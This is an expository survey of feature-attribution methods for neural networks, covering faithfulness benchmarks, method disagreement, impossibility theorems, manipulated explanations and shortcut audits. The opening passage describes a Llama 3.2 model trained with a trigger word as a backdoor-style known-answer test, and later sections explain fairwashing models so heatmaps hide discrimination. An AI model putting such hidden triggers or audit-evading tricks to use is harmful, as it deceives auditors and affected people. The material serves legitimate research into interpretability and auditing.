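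Lee and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model to give a fixed one-word response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They measured the share of the total score that each method gave to the trigger. In the version of the model that responded most reliably, the shares were 1.00 for removing one word at a time, 0.67 for Shapley values from random orders, 0.37 for LIME, 0.14 for Kernel SHAP and 0.04 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients may have given the trigger so little because the points between a word's embedding and the baseline don't correspond to any word. The task suits one-at-a-time removal particularly well, because a single word controls the response and nothing can replace it.

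Even a hand-built network may not have a single correct set of scores, because methods such as occlusion and Shapley values divide the credit differently when inputs interact. A benchmark has to use one convention, which penalizes methods that follow another. Lee and colleagues obtained their reference scores by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. They acknowledge that success on hand-built networks doesn't guarantee success on real ones.

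Planting a cue in the training data is a compromise between building a network by hand and using an ordinary one. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure for text in which Bastings and colleagues insert words that give away the label, confirm that the trained network uses them, and check whether the scores rank them near the top. Confirming this use is essential because the network may not use a planted cue. A 2026 experiment with watermarks applied the same idea to images.

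Lee and colleagues' image test has this weakness. They placed shapes on textured backgrounds and measured how much of the score fell inside the shape. When the backgrounds were unrelated to the label, 95 percent of the integrated gradients score fell inside the shape for a convolutional network, and 68 percent for a vision transformer. The lower figure could mean that the method fails on transformers, or that this transformer did use the background.

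### What researchers call faithfulness

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 publications on automatic tests of explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. Their scheme has seven qualities, including fidelity (their term for faithfulness), plausibility to people, continuity and consistency. Earlier reviews use "faithfulness", "fidelity" and "correctness" for overlapping sets of metrics, and some divide fidelity further into completeness and soundness.

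The tests in this section alone cover several meanings of faithfulness. Depending on the test, faithful scores might add up to the output, predict the effect of each removal, rank the regions correctly or identify the information a new network needs. A claim that a method is "more faithful" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the test, the target and the replacement for removed features.

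Overlap with a human-drawn outline doesn't show whether the scores describe the network, because the network may rely on something outside the outline. The overlap can also depend on an arbitrary threshold. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, counting every pixel that scored above a threshold as highlighted. When the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7, LIME moved from fourth place to first. Its overlap stayed at 0.157, while that of the region-based method XRAI fell from 0.278 to 0.148. Aksoy recommends combining the results over all thresholds to avoid having to choose one.

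### Whether the tests rank methods alike

The tests often give different answers about which method is best. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness metrics were only weakly correlated, and the best method on one metric was often the worst on another. Some metrics also depended strongly on settings that their inventors had not documented. Aksoy cites work by Nielsen and colleagues in which deletion and insertion gave contradictory results.

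Deletion and insertion can contradict each other even when both work as intended. Suppose a logit gains 4 if region A or region B is visible, and another 3 if region C is visible. The table gives the areas under both curves for three orders, which cover every case because swapping A and B makes no difference.

| Order | Logit during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Logit during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
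|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 7, 4, 4, 0 | 3.83 | 0, 3, 7, 7 | 4.50 |
| A, C, B | 7, 7, 4, 0 | 4.83 | 0, 4, 7, 7 | 4.83 |
| A, B, C | 7, 7, 3, 0 | 4.50 | 0, 4, 4, 7 | 3.83 |

The best order for insertion is the worst for deletion. Showing region A first helps the most, but removing it first has no effect because B can replace it. Averaging the two areas would hide this information about the network, so it is better to report both.

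Rankings sometimes agree. Most of Kavak and Wachinger's metrics, for example, favoured the same variant of integrated gradients. Agreement is most convincing when the metrics have different weaknesses, because two metrics that both fill removed pixels with grey can share the same error.

### Carrying the tests over to filters

Completeness applies to conductance as it does to input scores, provided that every path from the input to the output passes through the layer. For filters, weight randomization should be limited to the layers above the filter being scored. Randomizing the filter's own weights, or those of the layers below it, turns it into a different filter, so comparing its scores before and after makes little sense. A filter's activation does not depend on the layers above it, so activation used as a score always fails this test.

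To make a deletion curve for filters, one switches off filters instead of hiding image regions and must choose a value to replace their activations. Suppose a filter's activation is 5 on the image in question, 4 on average over the dataset and 1 on a comparison image, and the logit depends on this activation with a weight of 2.

| Replacement value | Drop in the logit | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|
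| Zero | 10 | The filter's whole contribution |
| Dataset mean (4) | 2 | How this image differs from a typical one |
| Activation on the other image (1) | 8 | How this image differs from that one |

All three replacements are valid, but they test different things, so the replacement should match the score. Conductance with a black baseline, for example, should be tested by replacing the filter's activation with its value on a black image. Setting filters to zero one at a time favours gradient times activation, as in the GoogLeNet experiment by Dhamdhere and colleagues.

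Some replacement values never occur in practice. A filter that is active on every image never outputs zero, and a filter that outputs either 0 or 10 may never output its mean of 5. Later layers may then react to the unusual value itself. An activation from another image occurs naturally, but its combination with the current image's other activations may not. Testing two replacement values shows whether the ranking depends on which one is used.

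The randomly chosen control filters should come from the same layers as the top-ranked filters. Damage to an early filter can affect all the layers after it, so a ranking that just put early filters first might beat a random selection from all layers.

Comparing filters after retraining with a new seed requires matching them first, since filter 17 in one network has no particular relation to filter 17 in another. One way is to pair filters whose activations rise and fall together over the same images. Without a reliable match, one can still compare overall properties, such as how many filters it takes to change a prediction.

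Another simple test works in any convolutional network and has a known answer. Setting all of an active filter's outgoing weights to zero stops it from affecting the output, so its recomputed influence score should be zero. Gradient times activation, conductance and ablation all pass. Activation fails, and Score-CAM can fail too because it never changes the filter itself.

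## Why methods disagree and what a score allows one to infer

The methods produced three different pairs of scores for the small network from the first section, all for the same input (3, 2) and output 4. Methods that need a baseline used (0, 0).

| Method | Scores for x1, x2 | Question the scores answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | How fast does the output change if this input changes slightly? |
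| Occlusion | 0, 0 | How far does the output fall if this input alone disappears? |
| LRP, basic rule | 0, 0 | What share of the output reaches this input if every unit and bias gets credit in proportion to its contribution? |
| Integrated gradients | 2.4, 1.6 | How much of the rise from the baseline comes from this input if both inputs grow together? |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2.4, 1.6 | The same, using one average slope for each ReLU |
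| Shapley values | 2, 2 | How much does this input add on average if the inputs arrive in random order? |

Every score in the table is exact, so none of the disagreement comes from numerical error. Equal scores can have different causes. The gradient is zero because the output is flat, occlusion gives zero because the inputs are redundant, and basic LRP gives zero because of a bias.

### How much methods disagree in practice

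For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use these methods. Twenty-one of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. By disagreement, they mostly meant that the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one thought the raw values from different methods weren't comparable.

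The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that both methods rank in the same position. If one method's top three are, in order, age, prior convictions and sex, and another's are prior convictions, age and sex, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is 1/3.

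They compared six methods on several models and kinds of data:

- **Criminal records, seven features:** For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants.
- **News articles:** Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- **Photographs:** LIME and Kernel SHAP, both scoring the same superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, both scoring pixels, had one of 0.001.

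The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. On the criminal records, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity, and the second estimates contribution. This difference can't explain all the disagreement, because other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly on pixels. Scores for single pixels are noisy, and ranking all the pixels gives the many unimportant ones as much weight as the few important ones.

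Krishna and colleagues also showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Sarpong and Commey suggest a better procedure, which is to check first that both methods use the same target and the same kind of feature, then compare their baselines and definitions of absence, and then rerun each method with more samples or steps. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is real. In the small network, the methods still disagree because they define influence differently.

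A benchmark may not settle which method to use either. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested 13 methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks and found that one common measure, faithfulness correlation, barely distinguished between the methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the network itself so that explanation methods agree more. Agreement about the new network doesn't show which method was right about the old one.

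### What complete and linear scores can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither of two common inferences is safe in general: that increasing a feature with a positive score would raise the output, and that a feature with a score of zero doesn't matter. It cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the study's measure of patient survival.

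The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.
- **The baseline is not confined to the immediate neighbourhood of the input.** The user wants to know what happens when the feature changes by up to some amount δ, and at least some baseline values lie further away than that.
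- **The class of possible models is rich.** It contains models with the local behaviours in question, joined to straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

The proof builds models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so the outputs between those two points can vary without changing the score. The three models below use an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, and each is linear between the listed points.

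| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Raises the output |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Lowers the output |
| C | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | −2 | Raises the output |

A and B have the same score but behave in opposite ways. A and C behave identically near the input, but their scores have opposite signs. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because a model can depend on this one feature and ignore the rest.

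Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide whether increasing a feature raises or lowers a model's output. Their probability of answering correctly depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the lowest probability among models where the output rises and the lowest among models where it falls add up to at most 1. A coin toss already reaches this limit with 0.5 + 0.5, as does always answering "raises", with 1 + 0.

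Plain gradients aren't complete and don't depend on a baseline, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They reliably show whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature, which integrated gradients and SHAP can fail to do, but gradients can also fail for larger changes.

### Two replies to the theorem

The theorem concerns worst cases, so it may not describe ordinary trained networks, which nobody chose to defeat the explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider averages over simple models. Suppose f(x) = a·x² − x at x = 1, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 percent of the time.

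The paper gives a general range of 25 to 50 percent for such errors, but the conditions it states are too weak to guarantee that range. A baseline fixed at 0.8 meets them, yet the signs then differ only about 2 percent of the time. This correction supports the reply, because a score is a better guide to local behaviour when the baseline is close to the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell which direction of change in a feature raises the output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test is harsh because it considers changes to only one pixel at a time, so it provides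 little evidence about whether a heatmap can identify an important region.

The other reply is to test the network directly. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, one can try many values in that range and see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, the output can't change faster than the inputs, and the user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 runs of the network detect such an effect over 90 percent of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but a dozen or so are enough for one feature. Ablating a filter is the same kind of direct test.

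A limit on how fast the network's behaviour changes can also make the scores themselves useful. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. They prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if the gradient's size is limited. Gradients become informative once their rate of change is limited too. Suppose the output's slope with respect to a feature is 2 and can change by at most 10 per unit of that feature. Then increasing the feature by 0.1 must raise the output by at least 2·0.1 − ½·10·0.1² = 0.15. Without the limit on its rate of change, the slope could reverse immediately.

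Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. These proofs cover tabular data and use a low standard for "informative", which a score can meet by ruling out some behaviour in a tiny region. Still, they suggest reporting a score with evidence of how stable the network is around the input.

### Rankings across equally good models

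A different theorem concerns retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j a higher importance score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of scores.

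The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, the class contains one model in which the first gets a higher score and another in which the second does. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well.

For example, suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the data. The models y = 2·x1 + x2 and y = x1 + 2·x2 then make identical predictions. At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the first model's scores are (2, 1) and the second's are (1, 2). A complete ranking must put one feature first, and stability requires the same ranking for both models. Ranking x1 first is therefore unfaithful to the second model, and ranking x2 first is unfaithful to the first.

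That is essentially the whole proof. Caraker and colleagues also proved the result in Lean, a program that checks every logical step, assuming only the Rashomon property. Their estimates of how often rankings change need further assumptions about how particular kinds of model learn.

Caraker and colleagues derive the Rashomon property by assuming that the features play interchangeable roles in the data and that the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee the property. Real features are rarely interchangeable, so one of a correlated pair may rank higher in nearly every model. Even so, the researchers found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In a breast cancer dataset, the order of one correlated pair differed between retrained models about 48 percent of the time.

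The theorem does not apply if one gives up any of the three properties. An explanation of one particular network does not need to be stable across other networks. To learn about the task, one can average the scores of many retrained models and accept ties. In the example, each feature then scores 1.5. Caraker and colleagues estimate the number of models needed as 2.71·σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average gap between two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap between models. If σ is twice Δ, the formula gives 11 models. However, the average describes the group of models and may be wrong about the one in use.

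A third option is to score correlated features as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theoretical argument for doing this. In the small network, occlusion, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give a score of 4 when x1 and x2 are treated as one feature.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what one can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, but integrated gradients has both.

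### Altering the input to change the explanation

Someone can also produce misleading scores on purpose. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, adjusted a photograph of a dog until its heatmap looked like the heatmap of a cat. They searched for a small change to the image that minimised

(distance between the new heatmap and the desired one)² + γ · (change in the network's output)²,

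where γ sets the balance between the two aims. It worked for six explanation methods on VGG-16, with 100 images each. People could hardly see the changes, and the predicted class stayed the same every time.

The method uses sharp bends in the network's function. The images that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point on it is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it greatly changes the gradient's direction without changing the output.

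Dombrowski and colleagues' defence is to replace each ReLU with the softplus function, log(1 + exp(βa))/β, when computing the explanation. Softplus rounds off the ReLU's corner at zero. A smaller β makes it rounder and lowers the maximum possible change in the gradient's direction. SmoothGrad has a similar effect but takes many more passes. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can still try to defeat it, though with much less success. With this defence, the scores describe a smoothed version of the network instead of the network itself.

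### Altering the model to change the explanation

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, change the model rather than the input. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, and the gradient shows the discrimination. The bank then adds tax paid as a feature. Tax is always 0.4 times income, so 0.4·income − tax is zero for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times this expression to the score changes no decision, but the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes gender look negligible.

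The same trick works on deep networks because real images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. Training determines the network's behaviour along the directions in which real images vary, but barely constrains it along the others. Anders and colleagues trained altered networks that kept approximately the same outputs but produced heatmaps the researchers had chosen, including on test images.

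Their defence is to keep only the part of the explanation that lies along directions in which the data vary. For the bank, income and tax must rise together, so a one-unit rise in income changes the score by 400.1 − 0.4·1,000 = 0.1, and gender's 0.9 stands out again. For images, one has to estimate these directions, so the defence depends on the quality of the estimate. A direct query also reveals the bank's use of gender, since changing an applicant's gender from −1 to 1, with income and tax fixed, raises the score by 1.8.

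LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to a related attack. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that these methods generate. The remedy is again to restrict the queries to realistic inputs, which requires a good model of the data.

### What a report of scores must state

Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist has ten items, which they illustrate with integrated gradients on an image classifier:

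| What to state | Their example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and target | ResNet-50, logit of the predicted class |
| 2. What counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed | Pixels |
| 3. Baseline | The image blurred over 30 pixels |
| 4. What "absent" means | The feature takes its baseline value |
| 5. Path or sampling scheme | Straight line, 200 steps |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Completeness, linearity, symmetry and others |
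| 7. Approximation error, samples and random seeds | Error below 1 percent compared with 2,000 steps |
| 8. Result of a randomization test | Passed |
| 9. One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Insertion area 0.74, max-sensitivity 0.18 |
| 10. Known weaknesses that may apply | Saturation, unnatural images along the path |

Even this example is incomplete under item 2, because it doesn't mention whether the heatmap shows signed or absolute scores.

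The checklist covers how the scores were obtained, but because of the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, it must also include the conclusion that the scores are meant to support and, where possible, a direct test of that conclusion. For example, testing the claim that a network relies on a watermark requires running the network with the watermark removed. A claim about the task rather than one network requires scores from several retrained networks.

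The checklist covers only input features. For a filter, a report should also state the layer and exact point at which the researchers measured it, how they combined the values across its feature map, and what activation replaced the filter's own in any ablation.

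## What the scores have shown about decisions, and what they have missed

In practice, people mostly use influence scores to look for shortcuts. A network that relies on a shortcut can be very accurate on test images from the same source as its training data and fail elsewhere. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. An audit for shortcuts has four steps:

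1. Score many inputs.
2. Sort the heatmaps into clusters that highlight similar things.
3. Form a hypothesis about the cue behind each cluster.
4. Change that cue in the inputs and measure the change in the output.

### The photographer's watermark

In the best-known audit, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to a classifier that recognized horses well. Some of the heatmaps highlighted a photographer's watermark instead of the horse. The watermark was much more common in horse pictures than in others, so it helped to predict the label. When they removed the watermark, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, the classifier labeled the picture "horse".

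To avoid inspecting thousands of heatmaps by eye, they introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how it works. For each pair of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ, SpRAy computes a similarity, for example

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

and sets it to zero unless the two are near neighbours. It collects the similarities in a matrix S and computes

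L = I − D⁻¹S,

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a few coordinates, and an ordinary clustering method then groups the heatmaps by these coordinates.

Suppose 90 heatmaps highlight the horse and 10 highlight the watermark. If chains of neighbours connect all the heatmaps within each group but none link the two groups, L has two eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero. Each is constant within each group, so using them as coordinates places the 100 heatmaps at just two points. Real groups overlap, which spreads the points into clouds. A person still has to work out what the heatmaps in each cloud have in common and whether it is a legitimate cue.

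### How well clustering finds known shortcuts

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on nine training sets with known shortcuts. In one pair of sets, the task was to tell smiling faces from others, and the shortcut was a watermark's opacity. In eight of the nine sets, the shortcut gave the wrong answer for only 1 or 2 percent of the images. Each group of exceptions had eight training images and two validation images.

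SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. For four of the nine datasets, it did not produce a complete set of usable labels. In one of the smile datasets, it labelled 30 non-smiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six of them did. When the shortcut for hair colour was the person's gender, the clusters often followed the background colour instead. In tissue images from two hospitals, SpRAy picked out a black bar covering part of some images rather than the difference in tint between the hospitals. The bar appeared in only one class, so it may have been a real shortcut that nobody had planted.

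Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers plotted the coordinates and drew the clusters by hand. They also tried many settings, including different layers for computing the scores. They concede that someone who didn't already know the shortcut might not have found it.

Finding a shortcut is useful partly because one can then try to remove it. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods, three of which appear in the table. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. RR-ClArC finds the direction in a layer's activations that represents the shortcut and penalizes the network for being sensitive to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network's answer changes. An expert then judges whether the true class has also changed, and the edited images in which only the shortcut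 changed are added to the training data. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, over the four combinations of class and shortcut when DFR and RR-ClArC were given the true group labels.

| Training set and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (symmetric version) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, watermark opacity (asymmetric version) | 59.4 | 58.2 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
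| Tissue, hospital tint (asymmetric version) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD was best on six of the nine sets. It needs no group labels, but the "expert" in these tests was a network trained on data without the shortcut, which the other methods lacked. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be valuable. When RR-ClArC used SpRAy's labels instead of the true ones, its accuracy on the follicles fell to 68.8 percent, which was worse than with no correction. Choosing settings was unreliable for every method that relied on the validation accuracy of groups with only two images.

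### Audits of medical networks

Shortcuts are a serious risk in medicine because hospitals differ in their equipment, image markings and how ill their patients are. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues used influence scores in an audit of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs. The networks seemed accurate but relied on shortcuts rather than signs of the disease, and did worse on images from other hospitals. In another study of COVID-19 radiographs, Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs and found that some networks classified the images as well as before, which is strong evidence of a shortcut and doesn't require a heatmap.

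In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) audited a transformer that classifies EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. They first checked AttnLRP on a task with a known answer, detecting heartbeats. The relevance was concentrated at the electrode closest to the heart, as it should be.

They then trained the transformer to tell whether a person was moving, or imagining moving, the left or right fist. Of five runs that fine-tuned the pretrained model, two exceeded 70 percent accuracy on new people, and the other three were close to chance. The runs that failed to generalize mostly had high relevance around the eyes. The cue for which fist to use was a marker on the left or right of the screen, so people's eye movements could reveal the answer. The successful runs relied on electrodes at the sides of the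 head, but the outermost of these are closer to brain areas associated with eye movement than to the hand areas, so even these runs may have used the wrong signal.

The sign of the relevance sometimes flipped between runs while the pattern stayed the same. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues also warn that reading heatmaps by eye is subjective, especially for EEG, where people have little intuition about what a sensible pattern looks like.

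In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) audited datasets instead of a particular network. They trained classifiers on five collections of clinical speech recordings, using either the full recordings or only the silent parts. In TORGO, a collection of speakers with and without a speech disorder called dysarthria, silence alone gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.82 to 0.90, depending on the features, while full recordings gave 0.72 to 0.87. In one set of recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, however, silence gave 0.46 to 0.59 and full recordings gave 0.74 to 0.87.

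Loudness had the highest Shapley values in a TORGO classifier, but it can depend on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. When Jouaiti and Ma equalized the loudness and retrained, the score was 0.83, about the same as the 0.82 for full recordings with the same features. Other features now had the highest Shapley values. The first classifier probably used loudness, but other cues could replace it. As with retraining after pruning, the new score shows only which cues are available.

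### Editing the suspected cue

Covering part of an image can itself disturb the network, so some researchers use an image generator to make realistic edits. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a chosen condition to a real chest radiograph and keeps the rest of the patient's anatomy largely the same. Radiologists judged about 93 percent of 800 edited images realistic.

Cooke and colleagues edited radiographs with no recorded findings to add one of six conditions at a time, then tested four existing models on the edited images. Adding a condition also raised the models' predictions for other conditions, whereas a model that recognizes each condition by its own signs should mostly raise its prediction for the added one. In a model called Ark+, adding a lung mass moved the image up by 20 to 58 percentile points in the ranking of predictions for every finding. When another of the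 models predicted a condition that was absent, its heatmaps highlighted the added condition rather than the place where the predicted one would appear.

The editing tool also made unrequested changes. An enlarged heart appeared in 35 to 50 percent of the images for most of the other conditions, and in 92 percent of those with added fluid in the lungs, so some of the extra predictions of an enlarged heart were correct. The edits may also contain changes too subtle for radiologists to see.

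Adding edited images to the training data improved a model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. AUC rose by 0.04 to 0.14 for the six conditions on test images from the training hospital, and it rose for five of the six on radiographs from Spain. Because each edited image had only one added condition, the retrained model tended to underestimate further conditions when one was present.

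Some cues are hard to edit without changing others. Making a skin lesion less symmetrical, for example, also changes its outline, area and average colour. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler instead measure the cue in many images and test whether it predicts the network's output among images of the same true class. They tried this on a network with a single filter that told boxes from crosses. Seven small patterns each identified the box perfectly, and all seven were strongly correlated with the output. Within each class, only the pattern that the filter had learned was still related to the output. The test can go wrong if, within a class, the cue occurs together with another cue that the network uses.

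### Would the watermark have stood out anyway?

A heatmap that highlights a watermark is evidence of a shortcut only if it would look different for a network that doesn't use the watermark as one. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained small convolutional networks in three settings:

- **Confounded:** a translucent watermark covers part of 80 percent of the dog images and 20 percent of the cat images, so it helps to predict the label.
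- **Balanced:** half of the images in each class have the watermark, so it reveals nothing about the label.
- **No watermark:** none of the training images have it.

They trained 25 networks per setting and tested them on all three kinds of data. The table gives the AUC in percent, where random guessing scores 50.

| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
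| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks used the watermark, since their performance fell sharply when it stopped predicting the class. The balanced networks did about equally well on all the test sets.

Clark and colleagues then scored every test image with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values), two LRP rules, and deconvolution, Zeiler and Fergus's method of projecting activity back to the pixels. For each heatmap, they divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 1 when the watermark was absent and about 2 when it was present for networks from every setting, including those trained on images without it.

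The next table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explains (R², in percent).

| Method | Watermark visible or not | Confounded or balanced training | Any of the three training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 2 | 11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 10 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 67 | 3 | 8 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 54 | 3 | 15 |

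The watermark therefore scored almost the same whether or not it was informative. The last column is higher because the networks trained without watermarks gave them the highest scores. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, also gave the watermark higher values, and the watermark's presence explained 39 percent of the variation in the detector's output.

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The photographs contained the same information, and networks trained on them did equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, making the watermark visible now lowered its ratio. With integrated gradients, it did so in the confounded and balanced settings. Only deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave a higher ratio when the watermark was visible.

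The default baseline of zero probably explains much of this reversal, because integrated gradients scales each pixel's score by its distance from the baseline. If the watermark brightens a pixel from 0.5 to 0.9, that distance grows. Inverting the values makes zero represent white instead of black, so the same brightening takes the pixel from 0.5 to 0.1 and the distance shrinks. LRP with the epsilon rule is close to gradient times input, so it has the same problem even though it has no explicit baseline.

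A second experiment, with 30,000 images of animals and vehicles, changed the lightness of whole photographs. With every method except deconvolution, the lightness values got a larger share of the score in brighter images, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training.

### What one can say in reply

The ratio uses absolute values, so it loses the signs of the scores, which could distinguish the networks. Suppose the two halves of a watermark score +2 and +2 for "dog" in one network, and +2 and −2 in another. The average absolute score is 2 in both, but the totals are 4 and 0, so the watermark supports "dog" overall only in the first network.

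Opposing scores are plausible in the balanced networks. Where the watermark covers an animal, the network can recover the fur underneath by subtracting the added brightness, and pixels that show only the watermark indicate how much to subtract. These pixels contain no information about the class, but the network uses them, so faithful scores for them should not be zero. Clark and colleagues, who call this effect suppression, object that people looking for shortcuts need to know whether a feature is informative about the class, and the scores can't show this.

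The high scores in networks trained without watermarks may also be partly right. These networks' AUC fell from 89.8 to 84.7 percent when most of the dog images had a watermark and most of the cat images didn't, so the unfamiliar pattern changed their outputs, probably by making them less likely to classify dogs as dogs.

The figure of 2 to 3 percent also depends on pooling images with and without the watermark. The watermark's visibility explains 61 to 70 percent of the variation in the confounded and balanced networks, and the training setting explains only about 5 to 10 percent of the rest. All five methods gave the watermark slightly higher scores in the confounded networks on average, but the difference is much too small to help interpret a single heatmap.

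Clark and colleagues chose default settings partly to match the 2019 study. They point out that nobody can tune a method to highlight an unknown shortcut. This is a good reason to use the defaults, but an auditor can still try several baselines without knowing the shortcut. They tested only one simple type of network and did not control how informative the animals themselves were.

None of these replies justifies the original interpretation of the horse heatmaps. The watermark would probably have stood out in them even if the classifier had learned nothing from it, so the heatmaps alone were weak evidence. The evidence that the classifier relied on the watermark comes from removing it and pasting it onto the car. The heatmaps were still useful for choosing what to test.

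### Comparing heatmaps across networks

Scoring the same images with different networks is one way to tell whether a network uses a cue or the cue is just prominent in the image. Edges that score highly in every network then matter less than differences between the networks' scores. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex. They divide each image into regions, rank the regions by each network's scores, and take each region's median rank over the test set. They then measure how closely the audited network's ranking matches the attribute network's after removing what the balanced network's ranking explains.

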